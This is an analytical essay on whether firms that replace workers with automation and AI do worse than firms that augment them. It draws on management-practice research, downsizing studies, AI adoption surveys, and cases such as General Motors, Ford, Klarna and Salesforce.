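The third claim in the table requires weak firms to leave regularly, as they did here, and not just in famous cases. But the businesses that left were probably not automation-first. A small independent shop in 1990 was more likely to have an ordinary till and a few long-serving assistants than a costly automated system. Such shops were traditional firms, and many of the chains that replaced them had scanners and computerised stock control. Some of those chains trained their staff well and others employed as few people as they could, but Foster and colleagues' results don't separate the two.

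Sales per worker also favours shops that need little labour, as it did self-service petrol stations. A closure doesn't always mean that the firm has failed. When a chain replaces a small shop with a bigger one nearby, the old shop counts as a closure and the new one as an entry.

### How badly run firms survive

Competition does not remove every firm that falls behind. Rivals in the same industry differ greatly in productivity, and the gaps often last for years. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, studied 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Total factor productivity was 32% higher for a firm at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.

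An automation-first firm might have missed the gain of about 5% that Brynjolfsson and Hitt linked to combining computers with decentralised work. That gain was worth having, but a firm without it would still have been ahead of many rivals that had other problems.

To see why some firms were so far behind, Bloom and Van Reenen had interviewers telephone plant managers in 2004 and score each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 management practices. The managers didn't know about the scores, and the interviewers didn't know how the firm was performing. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could judge what it actually did. At 64 of the firms, a second interviewer spoke to a different manager, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well.

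The management score does not measure augmentation, because a firm could earn a high score by dismissing poor performers as well as by using lean methods and rewarding good work. It is useful here because a low score indicates bad management, which nearly everyone would agree is a weakness. If firms can survive for a long time with bad management, they can presumably also survive a questionable decision about robots.

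Bloom and Van Reenen found that well-managed firms did better on every measure they tried, including productivity, profitability and sales growth. But customers shifted to these firms slowly. The researchers estimated that sales grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster at a firm at the 75th percentile for management than at one at the 25th. At that rate, if the two firms started at the same size, the better-managed one would take almost 40 years to become twice as large as the other.

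Badly managed firms were also more likely to go bankrupt, but only eight firms in the sample did so in the year after the interviews, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. By 2017 the survey had covered more than 12,000 firms in 35 countries, and PEDL (2017), a research programme on private firms in poorer countries, reported that better-managed firms were still more likely to survive.

Firms whose managers reported at least five competitors were better managed, on average, than those whose managers reported fewer. Management scores were also higher in industries with more imports or thinner profit margins. Family firms that had passed the job of chief executive to the eldest son were much worse managed. These firms made up about 15% of the sample in Britain and France but only 3% in Germany and the United States. Together, weak competition and inheritance by eldest sons accounted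 for about half of the very badly managed firms.

An owner who enjoys running the firm named after his family may accept low profits for decades. Bloom and Van Reenen gave other reasons why poor practices last. Managers may want to avoid the effort of change, news of better methods spreads slowly, and better management can cost more than it brings in. In the last case the firm is right not to change, even though it will look less productive than its rivals.

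It's less clear that competition improved management by driving out badly managed firms, since it might instead have made managers try harder. If the worst firms were closing, management scores should have varied less in competitive industries, because fewer very low ones would remain. Bloom and Van Reenen found that scores did vary slightly less, but called the evidence weak. They also found no clear sign that managers facing more competition worked longer hours, though people can work harder without staying later.

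With more data, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen later found that management scores were higher and varied less among older firms, as we would expect if the worst firms tend to close young. Management scores were also more closely linked to firm size where competition was stronger. These findings make it more plausible that competition removes weak firms or keeps them small, but young firms may also become more alike by learning from their mistakes.

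### General Motors' sheltered decades

Economists sometimes use the term "selection environment" for the outside pressures that decide which firms succeed, such as rivals, suppliers and regulators. General Motors faced weak pressures for decades. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few American companies dominated the car market and avoided competing too hard, so a manager could spend a whole career at General Motors without facing a much better rival.

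When such rivals arrived, managers at first explained away their success. During the 1970s they attributed the popularity of Japanese cars to low wages and poor working conditions in Japan. Some attributed it to the peculiar tastes of buyers on the East and West coasts, and some thought the figures on Toyota's productivity and quality were wrong. These explanations had some basis, since Japanese wages were lower, but they gave managers a reason not to examine how Toyota organised its factories.

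General Motors then lost market share for almost three decades before it went bankrupt, and it survived even that because the American government rescued it. Only 13% of the 500 largest American firms of 1963 were still among the 500 largest half a century later. So competition does eventually displace most leading firms, but it takes so long that a firm will have changed its products, managers and technology several times, which makes it very hard to trace the result to one decision about automation.

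Firms with few rivals can survive all kinds of mistakes, including years of spending on teams and training that achieve nothing. If automation-first firms lasted a long time in sheltered markets, we can infer little from that about whether augmentation-first firms would have beaten them in open ones.

### Firms that changed course

Competition can't drive out a firm that corrects its mistake in time. Tesla put people back where its machines had failed, Toyota dismantled the automation at Tahara, and Dollar General removed self-checkout from most of its shops.

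These reversals support the first claim in the table, that replacing workers brought worse results, at least for those tasks and in the managers' own judgement. They count against the second claim, because the firms survived. A defender of the popular view could reasonably argue that competition still forced managers to change before they lost too many customers, but this supports only a weaker claim, that competition removes bad strategies and not necessarily the firms that try them.

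A fair test of the milder claim would also count firms that moved towards automation. Thousands of American petrol stations gave up full service when drivers preferred cheaper self-service pumps, and Costco removed its self-checkouts but later brought them back. If Dollar General's decision is evidence that competition hurts firms that replace workers, then the petrol stations' decisions are evidence that it also hurts firms that keep them. A simpler explanation is that firms facing competition drop whatever loses money.

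Reversals can also distort the survival figures. Suppose 100 plants install robots and 20 fail to make them work. Five of these close, and the other 15 remove the robots and stay open. A researcher who then surveys the plants will find 80 robot users, all doing well, and will count the 15 that removed their robots as plants without robots. The researcher will not be able to tell from the data that a fifth of the projects failed. The 1988 factory survey could have missed some failures this way, because a plant that had already scrapped its robots would not have reported using them.

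Whether a firm can reverse a bad choice depends on how much money it has and what it has given up. Kroger could afford to close three of its automated warehouses, but the same problem might have bankrupted a small grocer. Competition may therefore drive out a small firm for a mistake that a large one could survive. A bank that wants to reopen closed branches may find that its former staff have taken other jobs and its customers have moved to other banks.

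### Why the famous cases mislead

Famous cases have done much to shape the popular belief, and writers don't choose cases at random. A factory full of broken robots makes a good story because it was expensive, someone important had promised that it would work, and there may be photographs. Journalists covered General Motors' robots and Tesla's conveyors for these reasons, and business schools teach such failures because the lesson is obvious.

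When a firm successfully replaces workers, its new equipment soon seems normal and people stop thinking of it as a replacement. Few people in a supermarket think of the clerks who once fetched the groceries, and few who see a car body think of the welders who used to join it by hand.

Failed augmentation gets little attention for a different reason. If a company trains 500 people to solve problems in teams and nothing improves, it usually stops the meetings after a year or two. That leaves no idle machinery for outsiders to see, and the managers who started the programme do not want to publicise its failure.

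An exception is Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden, where small teams of skilled workers built whole cars. Volvo opened it in the late 1980s and closed it in 1993, when sales were poor. Scholars have argued ever since about whether the method was at fault. Uddevalla is much less well known outside the field than Tesla's robots, but it is just as relevant to the comparison.

Uneven coverage can make automation look riskier than augmentation even when both fail at the same rate. In an invented example, 100 firms choose each strategy and 20 of each fail. Writers cover half of the automation failures but one in 20 of the automation successes. They cover a quarter of the augmentation successes, because readers like those stories, but one in 20 of the augmentation failures.

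| | Automation-first | Augmentation-first |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that fail | 20 | 20 |
| Published failures | 10 | 1 |
| Published successes | 4 | 20 |
| Failures as a share of published cases | 71% | 5% |

The two strategies failed equally often, but someone who read all 35 cases would conclude that replacing workers is usually a disaster and that augmenting them almost always works. They would conclude the same even if augmentation were riskier. If 40 of the augmentation-first firms had failed instead of 20, writers would have published two failures and 15 successes, so only 12% of the published augmentation cases would be failures.

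The real proportions are unknown, and some publications are biased in the opposite direction. Companies that sell robots and software publish many accounts of satisfied customers and few of returned machines, so trade brochures can give the impression that automation never fails.

More cases chosen in the same way would not remove either bias. A researcher would have to follow every firm that bought a certain machine in a certain period, as Koch and colleagues did with robots in Spain. More than a quarter of those firms later stopped using robots, a higher share than brochures would suggest but a lower one than the famous failures would suggest.

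## Do firms adopting AI show the same pattern?

Firms adopting AI partly show the same pattern. They have often grown, as firms with robots did, and investors value AI more at firms where staff outside the IT department know how to use it. But inventing AI that displaces workers has also made firms more valuable, by lowering their costs. Most of the evidence comes from AI much weaker than the systems firms can now buy.

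### Job cuts before AI

Firms cut staff long before AI, usually without much benefit. *Short-term pain for long-term gain?* (2024) combined 905 correlations from 114 sources on downsizing and financial performance. Firms that cut staff were less profitable one to two years later than firms that had not. After two years the gap was no longer clear, but the firms that had cut staff tended to be less profitable than before the cuts.

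These relationships were weak. The long-run correlation between downsizing and a firm's change in profitability was −0.12, so downsizing accounted for about 1.4% of the variation. Many firms must therefore have cut staff and done well.

Troubled firms also cut more staff, so their earlier problems explain part of the poor performance that follows. A firm that is losing customers needs money soon, and its managers can predict savings on wages better than new sales. Its profits might have kept falling even if it had dismissed nobody. The tendency for troubled firms to cut more was strongest in the 1980s. In the 1990s, when cutting staff became fashionable among healthy firms too, earlier performance no longer predicted which firms would cut. After 2000, firms again cut mostly when their own results had worsened.

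*Dumb and Dumber*, a study of American manufacturers, allowed for earlier performance and still found lower profitability after job cuts, especially in industries that do a lot of research. So the tendency of struggling firms to cut jobs probably doesn't fully explain the result, although managers may have made cuts because they expected problems that the accounts didn't yet show.

Investors seem to treat a layoff mainly as news about the firm's health. Eshghi and Astvansh (2023) combined studies of 34,594 layoff announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.549% in response, or about $55 million for a company worth $10 billion. Prices fell when firms were reacting to problems, but on average they did not move when a firm seemed to be acting before problems arose.

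### AI layoffs at American public companies

Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues studied whether layoffs connected with AI turn out differently. They combined several years of financial reports from American public companies, hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs, and millions of employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor.

Ma described the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced more job cuts caused by AI. Some cut jobs first to free up money for the investment. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, though shares in a few companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped. Companies whose employees wrote more favourably about AI were more productive. In Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial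 intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, Ma added that managers' optimism about AI showed no such relationship.

Ma concluded that laying people off to pay for AI is "self-defeating". In his view, the remaining employees fear for their jobs and become less productive, which cancels the gain from AI. This could be right, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't establish it.

The share prices offer little support. If investors had expected the layoffs to do serious damage, they would have sold the shares. A reaction near zero suggests they expected little change in the company's value or had seen the layoffs coming. The reaction is also slightly better than the average for layoffs in general, and similar to the average when healthy firms cut staff. Investors can be wrong, and one company's share price would not reflect the sales that other companies lose when dismissed workers spend less.

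The link between employees' opinions and productivity could have other causes. A well-run company may choose useful AI tools and train people to use them, which would raise productivity and improve employees' opinions of AI. A failing company may cut jobs and buy bad software, and its employees will complain about both.

Some Glassdoor data point to poor implementation. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promised more than they delivered, compared with 7.2% at companies that put execution first. Only a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback of the job also mentioned layoffs. Employees stuck with a tool that doesn't work may be annoyed and slow even if nobody has lost a job.

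In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) give better support to one part of Ma's explanation. They randomly gave 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain different information about AI, and news of job displacement lowered their intention to adopt it. Fear of displacement can therefore slow adoption, but the experiment measured what managers planned to do, not what their teams produced.

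Even if layoffs make the remaining workers less productive, the firm may still gain. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers who each cost $100,000 a year and together produce $150 million of value added. It spends $3 million a year on AI that can do the work of 100 of them, and dismisses those 100. It saves $10 million in wages, or $7 million after paying for the AI. If low morale reduces output by 2%, the firm loses $3 million and is still $4 million better off. It ends up worse off only if output falls by more than about 4.7%. To test Ma's conclusion, researchers would need to estimate the loss of output by comparing companies that were similar before some of them cut jobs.

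### What executives report

Researchers at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions about AI between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 69% of the firms surveyed used AI. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that nine in ten executives saw no impact from AI on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

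The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

This resembles the earlier productivity paradox with computers. The survey can't show whether replacing workers benefited firms, because so few executives had noticed any effect. It also ended before firms could use the much stronger AI agents released later in 2026.

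*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, is more positive. It reports gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. The two surveys may not conflict. If one firm in ten gained 10% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1%, even though 90% of executives would correctly report no effect. The reported gains were closely associated with innovation and demand, so firms may have benefited more from selling better products than from needing fewer people.

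In Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), companies reported an average productivity gain of 11.5% and a net job loss of 4%. This is weaker evidence, because the bank surveyed only companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five sectors where it expected large effects. Consultancies' surveys of managers who "regret" AI layoffs are weak evidence for the opposite view, because a manager may regret how the firm handled a layoff even if the layoff raised profits, and some of these consultancies sell advice on avoiding such regrets.

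Company accounts don't show a clear advantage for heavy users of AI either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that those using AI more extensively did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The gains may not have arrived yet, or firms with less productive employees may have been more eager to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit.

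### Early losses and later growth

The most detailed study of AI in factories, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found a dip followed by growth. It used Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021, along with performance data for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The study covered AI that learns from data to make predictions or recommendations, such as camera systems that spot faulty parts.

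McElheran and colleagues built an index of how much each plant used AI. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity at first. A second method, designed to separate the effect of AI from existing differences between plants that adopted it and plants that didn't, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had the necessary skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical of firms that were well prepared for AI.

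Profits fell too. Plants held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut workers. Wage savings, which De Neve and colleagues expect to give automation-first firms an early lead, did not prevent a loss here. However, businesses that used more AI grew faster over the four years to 2021. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was also associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity.

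The growth figures include only businesses that survived, so they may make AI look better than it was. But *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so adopters' growth probably doesn't just reflect an earlier productivity lead. Larger plants and those with more structured management were more likely to adopt AI, and these advantages could still have helped them grow.

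Older plants suffered most of the losses. About half of their loss in total factor productivity was associated with dropping structured management practices, which resemble lean production and had made the plants more productive. Unlike General Motors in the 1980s, these plants already had useful methods and gave them up.

This is good evidence that how a factory organises work affects what it gets from AI. It is less clear that augmenting workers would have avoided the losses, because structured management includes setting targets and tracking results as well as involving workers. McElheran and colleagues also didn't compare plants that kept their staff with plants that cut them.

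*Workforce Reskilling for AI* (Tambe, 2025) is closer to the popular idea of augmentation. It studies what happens when nurses, accountants, salespeople and other specialists learn to work with algorithms instead of leaving this to a technical department. For example, an accountant who understands a fraud-detection program can tell, without waiting for an engineer, when it has flagged an ordinary payment.

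Tambe tracked skills at large American public companies and found that investors valued AI investments more where these skills were spread among specialists. The pattern did not appear for other technologies, which makes it less likely that investors were simply rewarding good management. But share prices reflect expected profits, and Tambe did not measure whether the companies later became more productive. The skills may have spread at companies that were doing well for other reasons, which is also a problem in the earlier research on computers.

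### Does replacing AI pay less than augmenting AI?

Two studies separate kinds of AI that increase the demand for workers from kinds that reduce it. In *Displacement or Augmentation?*, Chen and Wang (2024) sorted more than 140,000 AI inventions in American patents from 2007 to 2023 by what the AI does. They then checked whether companies that patented each kind later employed more or fewer people in the occupations it affected. AI for learning, creativity or engaging with people was associated with more jobs, so they called it augmenting. AI for perception, such as recognising images, was associated with fewer jobs, so they called it displacing.

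Companies that patent a lot of AI may be better run than others. To deal with this, Chen and Wang used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient and that applications reach examiners more or less at random. A company that happens to get lenient examiners will receive more patents than an equally good company that gets strict ones.

| | Augmenting AI | Displacing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Total factor productivity** | Rose | No clear gain |
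| **Operating and wage costs** | Not the main source of benefit | Fell |
| **Market value relative to assets** | Rose | Rose |

Both kinds of AI therefore added to company value, which gives owners a reason to want either, but only augmenting AI showed a gain in total factor productivity. Displacing AI added more value where workers had less unemployment insurance, and augmenting AI added more where companies could hire easily.

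The study covers companies that invented AI, and these companies may have profited by selling it or keeping it from rivals. A shop that buys an image-recognition system gets neither advantage. The study's categories also describe the technology rather than the firm's strategy.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI increased both sales and employment. The effect on jobs depended on how firms used AI. Employment grew where they used it for computer security, for example, and fell where they used it for administrative processes. Like the French firms that adopted robots, these firms may have adopted AI because they were already expanding.

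### Ford, Klarna and other reversals

People often cite Ford as a company that regretted relying on AI. Over three years it brought back, hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers. According to GoAuto, Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product by itself once it was given the design requirements.

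*Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the veteran engineers train younger staff, run weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that had not worked well. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's quality survey. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said warranty and recall costs were falling.

Ford kept using AI, however. Its system uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check parts such as hose connections, and alerts a worker who can fix the fault before the part moves on. That is augmentation, and Ford thinks the combination of AI and experienced engineers produced the improvement, though nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Motor1 also pointed out that Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026, but that those recalls might affect more vehicles. It added that the veterans might be training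 the AI to replace them.

The case fits the argument that firms lose knowledge when they rely on machines too soon. It is weaker evidence about dismissals, because some of the 350 came from suppliers and others were promoted.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, made a clearer mistake on a much smaller scale. In 2025 it announced that an AI voice system would replace 45 customer service jobs. Staff and their union said calls were increasing, and the bank apologised and reversed the cuts within weeks. The mistake was embarrassing but did little financial harm to the bank, which earned about A$10 billion that year.

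Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, succeeded in automating customer service but also reversed some of it. In February 2024 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person, and Klarna began hiring people on flexible, Uber-like terms to answer calls. Customer Experience Dive reported complaints that the chatbot gave generic answers and struggled with complicated questions. Klarna said customer satisfaction had not fallen.

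But Klarna kept the chatbot. Between 2022 and 2025, its quarterly revenue rose from $433 million to $903 million while its workforce shrank from about 5,500 to under 3,000, according to Computer Weekly, so revenue per employee almost quadrupled. By then, AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before Klarna started hiring people again. Klarna made most of the later cuts in headcount by not replacing people who left, which probably hurt morale less than layoffs would have.

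In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna's revenue rose by another 12% and its net loss shrank, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026). Revenue reached $1.01 billion, but wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reported that profits fell short of analysts' expectations. Klarna is a good example of a firm that replaced workers and grew, but it has not yet become very profitable.

Klarna's revenue per employee also overstates the strategy's success. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna outsourced its customer service, so many of the agents the chatbot replaced had never been Klarna employees. Klarna would also have grown without the chatbot as more shops offered its payment plans.

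Salesforce, an American software company, replaced more of its own staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and it moved some of those people into other jobs. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it had a reason to advertise how well they worked. The cuts evidently didn't stop it from growing, since its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025 was about 9% higher than a year earlier, but support staff are a small part of what determines its sales.

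### When workers do a smaller share of the job

The history of robots and computers may be a poor guide to AI if AI takes over much more of the work than they did. Those machines left people a large share of the tasks. A welding robot still needed someone to load it, program it and find out why it had stopped, so a firm could gain a lot by making that person better at the job. AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves less for people to do.

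This could strengthen augmentation before ending it. Suppose 100 workers do a job, AI can do part of it almost instantly and very cheaply, and only people can do the rest.

| Share of the job that AI does | Workers needed for the same output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| All | 0 | – |

If training makes a worker 10% faster at the remaining tasks, it adds 0.1 units of output per worker in the first row and 1 unit in the third. Training one person is therefore worth ten times as much when AI does 90% of the job, provided the firm can sell the extra output. But unless sales grow tenfold, the firm needs fewer workers and so has fewer people to train. The best strategy may be to dismiss most workers and invest heavily in the few who remain, as the Seiko watch plant did with its robots and engineers. In the last row, training is worth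 nothing, and firms would compete mainly on the quality and price of their AI.

Some evidence suggests that firms are already handing over whole tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) examined how people and businesses used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When businesses connected Claude to their software, 77% of the recorded exchanges were automation, mostly full delegation of a task, and 12% were augmentation. In the chat application, the split was nearly even. But businesses probably connect AI to their software where tasks are easiest to delegate, and an employee may check the result afterwards. The records don't show whether anyone lost a job.

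The best reason to expect the old pattern to continue is that the tasks people still do can limit how much the whole firm produces. If agents write five times as much code but the same engineers still have to approve it, the firm can release little more software than before. In the model of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), productivity is particularly sensitive to such bottlenecks, where few people have the skill a task needs. A firm that had dismissed its most experienced engineers might then get little from its agents. Ford's experience fits this, but the model doesn't predict how long any particular bottleneck will last, and better AI may remove it.

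There is also evidence that firms move people to tasks AI can't do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Hampole and colleagues on differences in AI adoption between firms. The research found that higher productivity and moves into complementary work largely offset the loss of tasks to AI, so the net effect on employment was small. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, similarly judged in 2026 that AI's effect on total employment was probably still small.

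Much of this reassuring evidence describes older AI. McElheran and colleagues' performance data end in 2022, and the executives in the Atlanta Fed survey described three years when agents could do far less than they can now. But the evidence that AI can now do a day's work comes from individual tasks. A firm also has to decide which tasks matter, connect the AI to its records and take responsibility for mistakes. The older factories that lost productivity after adopting AI show how hard this can be even when the technology works.

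Slow organisational change may protect workers at established firms but not the firms themselves. Younger factories did better with AI than older ones, and Nubank, which never had tellers to replace, did better than banks with branches. If the same happens with AI agents, the main threat to an established firm may come from new competitors that need few employees from the start, regardless of how the firm treats its own employees.
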